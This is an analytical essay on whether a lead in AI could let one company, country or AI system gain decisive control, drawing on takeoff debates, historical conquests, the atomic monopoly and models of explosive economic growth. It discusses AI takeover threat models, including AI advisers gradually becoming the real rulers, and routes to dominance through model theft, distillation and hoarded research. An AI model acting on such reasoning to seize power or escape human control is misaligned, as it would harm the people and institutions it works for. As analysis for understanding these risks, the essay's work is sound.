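Researchers were debating whether one AI project could get far ahead of everyone else long before anyone had measurements that bore on the question. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on Hanson's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an AI able to improve its own design would use each gain to make the next one. A small team with the right insight could therefore go from an unimpressive system to an overwhelmingly powerful one before anyone else reacted. He pointed to evolution, where fairly modest changes to the primate brain gave humans abilities that chimpanzees entirely lack.

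Hanson thought a capable mind needs a huge stock of knowledge and many small tools, far more than one team can produce. Projects would buy, copy and trade these parts, so growth would speed up across the whole economy rather than within one team.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Building a leading model takes hundreds of millions of dollars, vast quantities of other people's writing and chips from a worldwide supply chain, and several companies have built similar models. That looks much more like what Hanson described. But one general training method has produced skill in law, programming and mathematics at once, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than the idea of many tools built separately.

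In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom framed the dispute as a comparison between the length of the takeoff, meaning the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and the second project's lag behind the first. If the takeoff lasts a week and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader finishes before the rival begins. If it lasts thirty years, many projects will be going through it at the same time. Takeoffs lasting months or a few years could go either way. The lag is hard to predict from past technology races, since the first Soviet and American satellites were about four months apart and the two countries' first atomic bombs were four years apart.

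Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single winner could emerge even from a gradual takeoff, which many people had thought safe from that outcome. For the sake of argument, he accepted a prediction by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo judged that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the world as it stood 30 years earlier. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be between about 4 months and 3 years. He put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to dominate at 30 per cent or more, even in Christiano's version of the future.

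Kokotajlo used a simple model of hoarding to explain how one project could get far ahead even if the rest of the world combined innovates faster. In the model, every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. Suppose the leader makes 12 secret discoveries a year and two rivals make 10 each. The rivals together make 20, but they don't share, so each falls 2 further behind the leader every year. If secret discoveries also speed up research, the gap widens even faster.

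Christiano replied that the model leaves out why companies sell their technology, which is to earn money that funds more research. A project that hoards its technology gives up that income and falls behind in compute. If the technology were good enough to make up for this, the project could come to dominate simply by selling products. A project with more compute than all its rivals combined would already account for a large part of world spending, so it would look more like a coalition of states than a company.

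Kokotajlo answered that investors could support a hoarder for a few years, and a government could do so for longer out of taxes. He also doubted that a company could come to dominate the world through sales, because someone would tax, nationalise or copy it first. Christiano agreed that a major state might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily. They still disagreed mainly about whether a company could do the same.

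Companies have since compromised by selling access to their models while keeping the weights secret. This brings in money without giving away the whole technology, but it ties up chips that could be used for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. A company that stopped selling access could roughly double its research compute at once, but it would need another source of funding.

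Kokotajlo's historical comparison also suits states better than companies. A great power sent back from 1940 to 1910 would arrive with an army, factories and millions of workers, while an AI company thirty years ahead would start with none of these.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now predicts very rapid progress soon, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause. His view on speed has shifted a lot, but he is warning about a takeover by AI systems, not about one company outrunning its competitors.

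### What might keep rivals close

Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventor to others, is the best reason to doubt that a lead will last. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery from leaving the country. An AI model should be easier to take, because its weights are a file, and a thief who copies that file gets all of the model's current capabilities.

A stolen model goes out of date, however. A month-old copy would be about 1 point behind at the old pace of 14 points a year, and about 12 points behind at ten times that pace. The thief also needs chips to run it, and a country with a twentieth of the world's supply could run far fewer copies than the United States. Stealing the training recipe would help more, since the thief could use it to keep improving the model.

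Kokotajlo expects research to speed up much more than leaks do, because companies will still consist of people whom spies have to get past. He points out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. But much of that delay came from finding uranium and building reactors, so it is a better guide to how long a rival would need to catch up in chips than in software.

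A rival can get some of the benefit of the leader's research without spying, through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The rival pays to send the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Distillation probably helps explain why followers can stay close with less compute, though public lag figures cannot show how much.

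The leader can defend itself by hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, blocking suspicious customers or keeping its best model for internal use. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may gain another advantage by continually training their models on feedback from their own users. A rival that sees only the answers doesn't get that feedback. Selling nothing is the most secure option, but it faces Christiano's objection about money.

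Other objections concern the explosion itself. AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, however good, and tests take chips. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million extra AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips. METR's finding shows that progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute, but not how far this can go. If compute does set the limit, the advantage will go to whoever has the most, and in 2025 the top developer had less than three times as much as the fifth.

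Research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. A standard model from the economics of growth shows when this would stop an explosion:

growth rate of A = k · R^λ / A^β

A is the quality of AI software, R is the amount of research work and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research work helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or compete for the same chips. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software means more research work. If R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress keeps accelerating if λ is greater than β. If β is greater, each improvement takes longer than the last and the explosion dies out.

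Nobody has measured these exponents well enough to settle the question. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) explains why METR's result is some evidence for the faster case. AI adds research work but not chips or data, so doubling overall progress takes much more than twice the research work. If λ were 0.5, it would take four times as much. AI may therefore already be adding more research work than the twofold figure suggests. A tenfold pace would be hard to reach for the same reason. With λ at 0.5, it would take a hundred times the research work, and more as ideas became harder to find.

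### How large a lead, and for how long

The premise depends on a lead in capability that is large and lasts long enough to use. Kokotajlo's yardstick of 30 years of ordinary progress gives a rough idea of how large. A three-month lead is worth six months of ordinary progress at METR's twofold pace and two and a half years at a tenfold pace. To be worth 30 years, a three-month lead would require progress at 120 times the ordinary rate, and a one-year lead would require 30 times. The yardstick comes from wars between industrial states, and a smaller lead in AI might be enough, particularly against computer networks. Still, at anything like the present pace, a lead of a few months is worth far less than 30 years of ordinary progress.

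How long a lead must last depends on what the leader needs to do with it. If the leader needs a year to build factories and weapons, a follower three months behind will match the systems the leader started with while nine months of building remain. The leader's systems will have improved by then, but the follower's may be good enough for defense. An attack that needed only software might be finished within three months. In either case, the leader has to stay ahead of all its rivals working together, including any that have stolen its model, until they can no longer stop it.

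## What earlier technological leads achieved

Even if one actor gets far ahead in AI, the claim holds only if that lead turns into control over everyone else. Nobody has yet had a commanding lead in AI, so people who argue about whether this would happen use evidence from history. Some, like Hendrycks, point to the Conquistadors, and others to the American atomic monopoly. In both cases the technology mattered, but so did many other factors.

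### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo develops the Conquistador comparison to answer people who assume that an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, hoping to conquer an empire of several million people. He talked his way into the capital, Tenochtitlán, and took the emperor hostage. The Aztecs drove him out in mid-1520 with heavy losses, but he returned and captured the city in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor Atahualpa at a meeting and ruled through him for some months before killing him. From 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, so that Portugal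 could shut others out of the trade. Kokotajlo considers that plan complete by 1513, but this overstates Afonso's success, because his attack on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, failed that year.

The lead in weapons was real but not enormous. Horses, steel and gunpowder were new to the Americas, but the guns were slow to reload and most of the fighting was with swords. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo added that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo concludes that a modest technological lead was enough when the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks they learned from earlier conquests in the Canary Islands and along the African coast.

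The conquistadors also had a great deal of local help. For the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, many from cities that resented Aztec rule. Kokotajlo includes this help in his theory. He thinks a military takeover depends largely on persuading people to obey you, and that each victory brings allies for the next battle.

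International relations scholar J. C. Sharman draws nearly the opposite lesson. His article *Myths of military revolution* argues that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution by winning local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-Western states. According to the New York Journal of Books' review of his 2019 book, *Empires of the Weak*, he attributes their expansion in the Americas to alliances and European diseases rather than better weapons. Spaniards may have made up barely one in a hundred of the besiegers at Tenochtitlán, which would make the city's fall largely a revolt by the Aztecs' subjects and enemies. The Spaniards led it and later broke their treaties with the allies who had won it for them.

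Smallpox reached the Aztec capital between Cortés's expulsion and his return. In Peru an epidemic killed the previous emperor and set off a civil war between his sons, which Atahualpa had only just won when Pizarro arrived. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that disease explained these conquests far better than technology or strategy. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew this after reading three histories of the period. One of his replies was that even if disease had cut an empire's strength by 90 per cent, a force facing odds of 10,000 to 1 would still have faced odds of 1,000 to 1. This assumes that strength falls in proportion to population, but an army that has lost its commanders may lose a much larger share of its strength.

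Afonso's case is better evidence of what a technological lead can achieve, since he had no help from plague or civil war. But he captured ports rather than governing empires, so he controlled fewer people than the winners in the other cases.

Control of the interior came slowly. Pizarro captured the emperor within months, but the Incas' last resistance ended only in 1572, and rebels in an earlier rising wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. In the first years the Spaniards mostly left local rulers in place and collected tribute through them. After that the conquests lasted a long time. Spain held Mexico for three centuries, and Portugal lost Malacca to the Dutch in 1641 but kept Goa until 1961.

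### Omdurman and Adwa

Europeans had a much bigger lead in the nineteenth century. The historian Daniel Headrick argued in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that steamboats, quinine and better firearms played a major role in the conquest of Africa and much of Asia. Europeans controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 per cent in 1914, according to one estimate he cites in *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to his later book *Power over Peoples* (2010). He wrote the later book partly because he worried that readers would treat his conclusion about one period as a law of history.

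The Battle of Omdurman, in Sudan, is the usual example of how much the new weapons could do. On 2 September 1898, about 25,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers under General Herbert Kitchener faced some 50,000 men of the Mahdist state, an Islamic government that had expelled the Egyptians thirteen years earlier. Kitchener had Maxim machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats on the Nile. Most of the Mahdists had spears, swords or older rifles. About 10,000 Mahdists died that day, compared with about 50 of Kitchener's men. Kitchener had to build a railway across the desert to get his army there, and most of his troops were Egyptian or Sudanese. Britain then governed Sudan, nominally in partnership with Egypt, until 1956.

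Two and a half years before Omdurman, Italy tried to conquer Ethiopia. At Adwa, on 1 March 1896, roughly 17,000 Italian and Eritrean soldiers fought about 100,000 Ethiopians under the emperor Menelik II. Menelik had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from Europeans, including the Italians. The Italian brigades lost touch in the mountains, and the Ethiopians destroyed them one at a time, killing about 6,000 men. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, and held the country for five years.

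Italy was richer and more industrial than Ethiopia, just as Britain was richer and more industrial than the Mahdist state. The difference was whether their opponents had already obtained the weapons that counted. A reviewer of *Power over Peoples* in Connections concludes from Headrick's evidence that technological superiority brings diminishing returns, that opponents can often copy it easily, and that overconfident attackers sometimes waste it, as they did in Ethiopia. The reviewer finds errors in the book and thinks it underrates what local people contributed to European empires, but calls its overall conclusions surely right.

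Menelik could buy rifles because European powers were competing with one another, and France and Russia did not want Italy to enlarge its empire. Europeans controlled 84.4 per cent of the world's land in 1914, but that land was divided among several rival states, which went to war with one another that summer. When several competitors share a technological lead, it is hard for any one of them to use it against everyone else, and some will have a motive to arm a rival's victims.

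### Britain's industrial lead

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and no rival matched its factories until the last decades of the nineteenth century. Its wealth paid for the strongest navy in the world. In 1842, after Britain had used steamers to fight along China's rivers, China ceded Hong Kong and opened five ports to British trade. But in January of that year, Afghan fighters had annihilated a British army retreating from Kabul. Britain's industrial lead gave it still less power over other European states. It fought Russia in the Crimea alongside France, and it did not stop Prussia from uniting Germany.

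To explain why Britain gained as much as it did, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the country that adopts a general-purpose technology most widely gains more than the country that invents it or dominates one exciting new industry. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, can change most parts of an economy. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss the book in a review roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

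Mechanisation spread through many trades in Britain because the country had plenty of practical engineers, some of whom learned at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes. Germany later led the world in chemistry, yet the United States overtook Britain because American firms across the economy adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, but American businesses used computers more.

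If Ding is right, owning the best AI would matter less than having hospitals, factories and ministries whose staff know how to use it. Building that knowledge has taken decades in the past and requires teaching the technology to many people. This is a problem for the hoarding strategy that Kokotajlo modelled, because a company that keeps its discoveries to itself also keeps them out of most of the economy.

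Daniel Drezner, one of Ding's reviewers, complained that the theory works mainly in hindsight, because nobody can reliably say in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Another reviewer, David Kang, thought Japan was too small to overtake the United States. Ding replied that in the early 1990s Japan's economy had reached 71 per cent of the size of America's, and its output per person about 85 per cent of the American level. The most relevant doubt here comes from two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who ask whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If AI agents could install themselves in an office and learn its work, the delay might be much shorter than decades.

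Even then, the prize in Ding's theory is economic leadership. None of the countries that won it could give orders to the others.

### The atomic monopoly

From 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Pimpale considers the early Cold War a close analogue to being first to reach superintelligence. The table compares the official counts, which the U.S. Department of Energy released in 1993, with the higher counts in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, part of a standard statistical reference work.

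| Year | Weapons (official) | Total explosive power, megatons (official) | Weapons (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

On either count the arsenal was tiny for most of the period, and the bombs were not ready to use. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), the armed forces did not have teams to assemble the few they owned. When President Harry Truman learned the true state of the arsenal in 1947, someone who was present recalled that he "looked grim and gray". Planners estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs, and the United States needed about six years to build that many. The official count first passed 400 in 1951, two years after the first Soviet test ended the four-year American lead.

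Even a much larger attack might have failed. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic strikes on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country. Germany had occupied a huge part of the Soviet Union in 1941 and 1942, including much of its industry, and the Soviets had fought on and won. Their army in central Europe could also have marched west in response.

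Some people wanted to use the monopoly anyway. The military historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war, meaning an attack on an enemy before it becomes too dangerous, was widespread among American leaders. They were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a strong national ideal. But in August 1950, the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, gave a public speech calling for a war to compel cooperation for peace. The government disowned the speech.

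The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued several times between 1945 and 1948 that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He thought Moscow would probably give way, and he was prepared for war if it did not. He could not have known that in 1947 the West had only 13 atomic bombs to back such a threat. For some years he denied having held this view, but in a 1959 BBC interview he said it was entirely true that he had advocated preventive war and that he did not repent of it. His reasoning was close to the modern argument that a well-meaning leader should use a temporary advantage before it disappears.

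Official American policy was to trade the atomic monopoly for a permanent system of control. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, starting with uranium mines. This would have made cheating easier to detect, because an inspector who found a secret mine would not have had to prove what the uranium was for. No country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working.

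The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It was already building its own, and it had little reason to trust an authority in which the Americans and their friends would outvote it. The plan was effectively dead by the end of the year. It would have created a world authority with power over one technology, which is not the same as American domination, but the Soviet government still refused it.

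The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world. Up to 1948 this was mostly because it could not, but restraint is a better explanation for the years that followed. By June 1950 the Americans had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to drop them on Soviet targets. The Soviets could hit the United States only with one-way bomber flights or bombs smuggled into a harbour. The United States was in a stronger position than it had ever been as the only nuclear power, and it still did not attack. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, later gave "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets" as his reason for ruling out such a war.

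The United States gained surprisingly little from its monopoly on nuclear weapons. The two bombs dropped on Japan helped to end the Second World War. But the monopoly did not prevent the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, or Stalin's blockade of West Berlin, which began that June and lasted almost a year. The bomb may have deterred an invasion of western Europe, though nobody knows whether Stalin would otherwise have tried one.

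The Americans also misjudged how long their lead would last. In 1948 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) lists later advances that were supposed to restore American superiority, including the hydrogen bomb, longer-range missiles and greater accuracy. The Soviet Union eventually matched them all, and Norris judges that the United States could never exploit its lead. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), but by then a Soviet second strike would have destroyed much of the United States.

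### Iraq and Afghanistan

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no country could match the American armed forces. That year an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in six weeks, and the ground war took 100 hours. In late 2001 American aircraft, a few hundred special forces and intelligence officers, and many Afghan allies brought down the Taliban government in about two months. Baghdad fell three weeks into the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

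In both Iraq and Afghanistan, the occupation lasted many times longer than the invasion. American troops fought insurgents in Iraq until 2011 and returned in 2014 after the jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul. They stayed in Afghanistan for twenty years, and the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, before the last American troops had left.

Headrick published his book before that defeat, but the defeat fits his argument that power over nature "does not necessarily confer power over people with less advanced technologies". In his account, France, the Soviet Union and the United States all controlled the air but lost to guerrillas on the ground. These wars illustrate the difference between power to do things and power over people. Bombing can destroy an army that gathers in one place, but it doesn't help soldiers identify insurgents among villagers or make local officials honest.

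American restraint may partly explain these failures, which would make them weaker evidence of the limits of technology. The United States could have destroyed either country quickly, and chose not to because of law, conscience and public opinion. But destroying a country leaves nobody there to rule. The Soviet Union also failed in Afghanistan between 1979 and 1989, although it showed far less restraint in a war that killed perhaps a million Afghans.

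The United States' technological lead over the Taliban easily met Kokotajlo's standard of 30 years of ordinary progress. That standard measures whether one side could defeat the other, and it is much less useful for predicting whether the winner can govern.

### Choosing the analogies

Famous conquests are a biased sample because people remember them for succeeding. To estimate how often a technological lead brings control, one should start with a list of leads and count how many brought it. Starting with a list of conquests would instead show how often conquerors had better technology.

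Kokotajlo saw the problem and argued that three such victories by people from one small region within a few decades could not be a coincidence. He also argued that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. When someone at his talk asked about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He did not have a full answer for the rest of the world.

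Technological leads often failed to bring conquest. According to Princeton University Press' summary of *Power over Peoples*, the weapons and methods that won Mexico and Peru were ineffective in Chile and Africa. The Mapuche people of southern Chile kept their independence into the nineteenth century. Portugal and the Habsburgs committed vast numbers of men and sums of money to North Africa and gained very little, and in 1698 the Omanis captured Mombasa from the Portuguese despite its European-style fortress. Sharman, quoted in the Asian Review of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*, complains that historians have combined a few famous victories, beginning with Cortés's, into "a false story of four centuries of Western dominance".

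Sharman's counting has its own bias. He says that Europeans "didn't win in the end" because their empires fell, but by that standard every empire eventually counts as a failure, even Spain's, which ruled people for three hundred years. He also plays down some real European advantages, especially in finance and at sea.

The British East India Company is the nearest historical match to a technology firm that takes over a country. It won the Battle of Plassey in 1757 after the enemy's commander agreed to change sides, and used the victory to gain Bengal's tax revenue. By the 1790s it had more revenue than any other power in India. Headrick credits its success mainly to tactics and organisation rather than weapons. The British Parliament began regulating the company in 1773 and took India away from it in 1858.

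The East India Company conquered a large part of a continent, so the idea of a company taking control on that scale should not be dismissed as absurd. The conquest took about a century and required an army made up mostly of Indians and the tolerance of a British government that could abolish the company's rule. More generally, technological leads won battles fairly reliably. They brought lasting control where local people were divided or dying of disease, or where enough of them were willing to serve the newcomers. No lead has ever given one actor control of the world, but there have been few very large leads, so this record does not rule out an exception.

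### A lead in intelligence

People who expect AI to be the exception reply that every earlier technological lead was in tools. An AI system might recruit allies, plan a campaign and run a tax office, which a Maxim gun could not do.

Kokotajlo's reading of the Conquistadors gives this reply some support. If the Spaniards won because they were somewhat better than their enemies at strategy and diplomacy, an AI system with a similar advantage might not need a miraculous weapon. He imagines people who take advice from AI defeating people who do not, and the AI advisers gradually becoming the real rulers. But he has no independent measure of the Spaniards' skill. He infers it because their technology seems too modest to explain their victories, and the ambitions of their allies could also explain what the technology does not. He also attributes that skill to experience rather than intelligence,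 and the other side could gain experience too if it survived long enough.

The reply also rules out using earlier conquests as evidence. If a lead in intelligence is so different from earlier technological leads that the defeats at Adwa and Kabul do not count against it, then the conquest of Tenochtitlán does not count in its favour.

Greater intelligence would have helped more with some of these past failures than with others. Some of the trouble in Afghanistan arose because few American officers spoke the local languages or knew who was related to whom, and they depended on officials who stole. AI that could translate, keep track of millions of people and do the officials' work would have helped with all of that. In 1947 the United States was short of plutonium, and better scientists could have sped up production but would still have needed reactors. Menelik had his rifles because other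 powers were willing to sell them, and a cleverer Italian government could not have stopped France from arming Ethiopia. A lead in intelligence would therefore help most with governing people after defeating them, which earlier technological leaders did worst. It would help less with factories that take years to build, or with rivals who have nearly the same technology and their own reasons for sharing it.

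## From an AI lead to economic dominance

A country with a large lead in AI might be able to dominate without war, by letting its economy grow until every other country's was tiny by comparison. Earlier leaders in technology had to win wars and then govern people who resented them. Tom Davidson makes this case in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. He calls the essay speculative and does not address whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

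### Growth that speeds up

Economies usually grow exponentially, by about the same percentage every year. If two countries both grow at 3 per cent, the one that starts with 60 per cent of their combined output still has 60 per cent a century later.

Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that for most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent, but only a few hundred more to reach 3 per cent. This feedback loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI that could do nearly all human work, including physical work, would restore it, because a country could turn output directly into more workers by building chips and robots.

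To show what this would do to relative sizes, Davidson uses a formula for accelerating growth:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t)

Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is the number of years, and k sets how strongly output affects the growth rate. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. With k = 0.001, an economy of 60 initially grows at 6 per cent a year and an economy of 40 at 4 per cent.

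| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | about 6,000 | about 118 | 98% |

The smaller economy nearly triples in size but still becomes almost irrelevant. It follows the same path as the larger one, about eight years behind. At the start, the larger economy is 50 per cent bigger. By the end, it is about 50 times as big, because the same eight-year lead is worth more when growth is faster, just as a three-month lead in AI research is worth more when research goes faster.

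The larger economy's output becomes infinite under the formula after 16 years and 8 months. That is impossible, so the formula can describe growth only until energy, materials or the limits of technology slow it down. The example also assumes that the two countries never trade or copy each other.

### Trade

When countries trade with one another, their growth is closer to that of a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded with one another but not with the United States, they would form an economy about three times its size and would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

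Davidson finds it plausible that a leader in AI would come to dominate the world economy. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. He calculates that a similar gain would take the United States from 25 to about 72 per cent, or China from a fifth to two-thirds. The comparison favours his view, since Britain took four centuries, most of them before it industrialised, and a country starting at 1 per cent has far more room to grow than one starting at 25.

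A coalition could reach a majority sooner. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent of world output, a bare majority. Without the European Union, their share would be about 35 per cent.

No country could make everything it needs, either. To produce advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, has learned over decades. Davidson replies that if a sudden break in trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still produce most of the world's output. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that preserved its lead. If economies were doubling every year or faster, they would soon make up the lost output.

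His reply depends on both sides losing about the same share of their output. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and everyone else with 40. If the leader's output fell to a third and everyone else's only to a half, each side would have 20 and the leader would no longer have a majority.

### Copying

Davidson finds the objection that technology spreads the hardest to answer. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century, partly by copying technology. Followers can sometimes learn a lot from very little information. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that results improved as the model used more compute to answer, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Buyers can also take a robot or a chip apart to learn how it works.

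The leader's own companies would help spread the technology. American AI might supply unlimited engineering advice, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are in other countries. An American company could earn a great deal by using its AI to help German workers build better robots with German machines. The first advanced robots might then be in Germany, where they would build the next ones, and the German government could tax the proceeds.

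To prevent this, the leading country would have to forbid sales that make it richer. Davidson doubts the United States would normally do so, since its companies compete with one another and many of its citizens would object to cutting off other democracies. It might do so if a small group had seized the government. He thinks the most likely case is a group of allies extending today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian states.

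Kokotajlo, commenting on the essay, thought Davidson was too worried about copying. He argued that engineers without superintelligence would need months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. He also argued that China, or perhaps even Israel, could use a six-month lead to outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. But he conceded that Israel would probably lose such a lead to the United States, which has far more chips.

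Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, so copying would also speed up. He thought companies such as ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because they could wait six months and deal with the second-placed developer instead. Kokotajlo expected a superintelligence to get around such a company by buying it, bribing its staff or going to its suppliers.

By the end of the exchange, Davidson agreed that a six-month lead could be a very big advantage during an intelligence explosion. The remaining question was how fast factories and robots could multiply before the followers' AI caught up. If the number of factories and robots doubled every year, a six-month head start would make the leader's stock only 1.4 times as large as it would otherwise be. If it doubled every month, the leader's stock would be 64 times as large. Davidson guesses that doubling would take about a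 year just after AI can do nearly all human work, while Kokotajlo expects much faster growth.

### Later splits and resources in space

A coalition that outgrew everyone else would set a precedent for a majority of its members to later outgrow the rest, like Bostrom's conspirators, who keep shutting one another out. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a coalition together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. Members might also use AI to make binding promises to one another, though he does not explain how. A coalition with just over half of world output would be especially vulnerable to breakaways, since losing even a small member could end its majority.

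Davidson's second route to dominance is to take resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would have vastly more energy than all other countries. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of the resources in space, particularly if other countries saw what was at stake.

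A proportionate share might be enough to preserve an existing lead. If technology eventually reaches its limits, the leader will stop growing and the others will catch up. But if the leader has taken 90 per cent of the solar system's energy by then, the others will have much less energy to grow with.

### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which would give it nearly all of the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality. Then it would need to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings, before another developer caught up.

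He puts the productive capital of the rest of the world at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy. The company would have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion of them and had nine months, they would need to double every month:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

If they doubled once a year instead, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson later decided that the nine months should start when AI's rapid self-improvement ends, because only then might a rival be able to match the company's AI. The later start gives the company more time and better technology, but he still thinks it would probably not achieve economic dominance.

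A starting sum of $1 trillion is now conceivable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the company's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. But much of that spending is due after 2030, and data centres do not build more data centres. A company also has less control over its trade than a state does. Davidson expects a government to have strong security reasons to intervene, since it could see that this much industry might soon produce weapons.

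### Why growth might not speed up

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth anywhere near this much. He defines explosive growth as global growth of more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the present rate. In a survey he discusses, every expert gave a 90 per cent chance that growth in output per person would average less than 5 per cent a year up to 2100. However, the survey gave them no information about advanced AI, and few of them specialised in such long-range forecasts.

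The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's 2021 report and based his doubts on bottlenecks. As people get better at making something, it becomes a smaller share of the economy, and whatever is still hard to do limits total output. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Productivity like this has made food so cheap that farming, once about half of the economy, is now only a couple of per cent. Self-driving cars would save labour without getting anyone across town faster, and a brilliant AI physicist might still have to wait for a bigger particle collider.

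Jones and Davidson disagreed about how much this matters. If AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive, Jones calculated, output would rise by only 50 per cent, but Davidson thought it would quadruple. A standard model gives the limit as:

output after / output before = (1/s)^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of tasks that AI cannot improve. The number σ, which is below 1, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Davidson used σ = 2/3, which gives a limit of 4. The formula gives Jones's 50 per cent if σ is about 0.37. The formula assumes that output in the remaining tasks stays fixed, so the true limit would be higher if workers moved into them.

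This matters a good deal for the outgrowing argument. If only the United States benefited, a 50 per cent gain would raise its share of world output from 25 to 33 per cent, while a fourfold gain would give it the majority it needs, at 57 per cent. If AI could do 90 per cent of tasks, output could rise about fourfold with the σ that fits Jones's figure, and a hundredfold with Davidson's.

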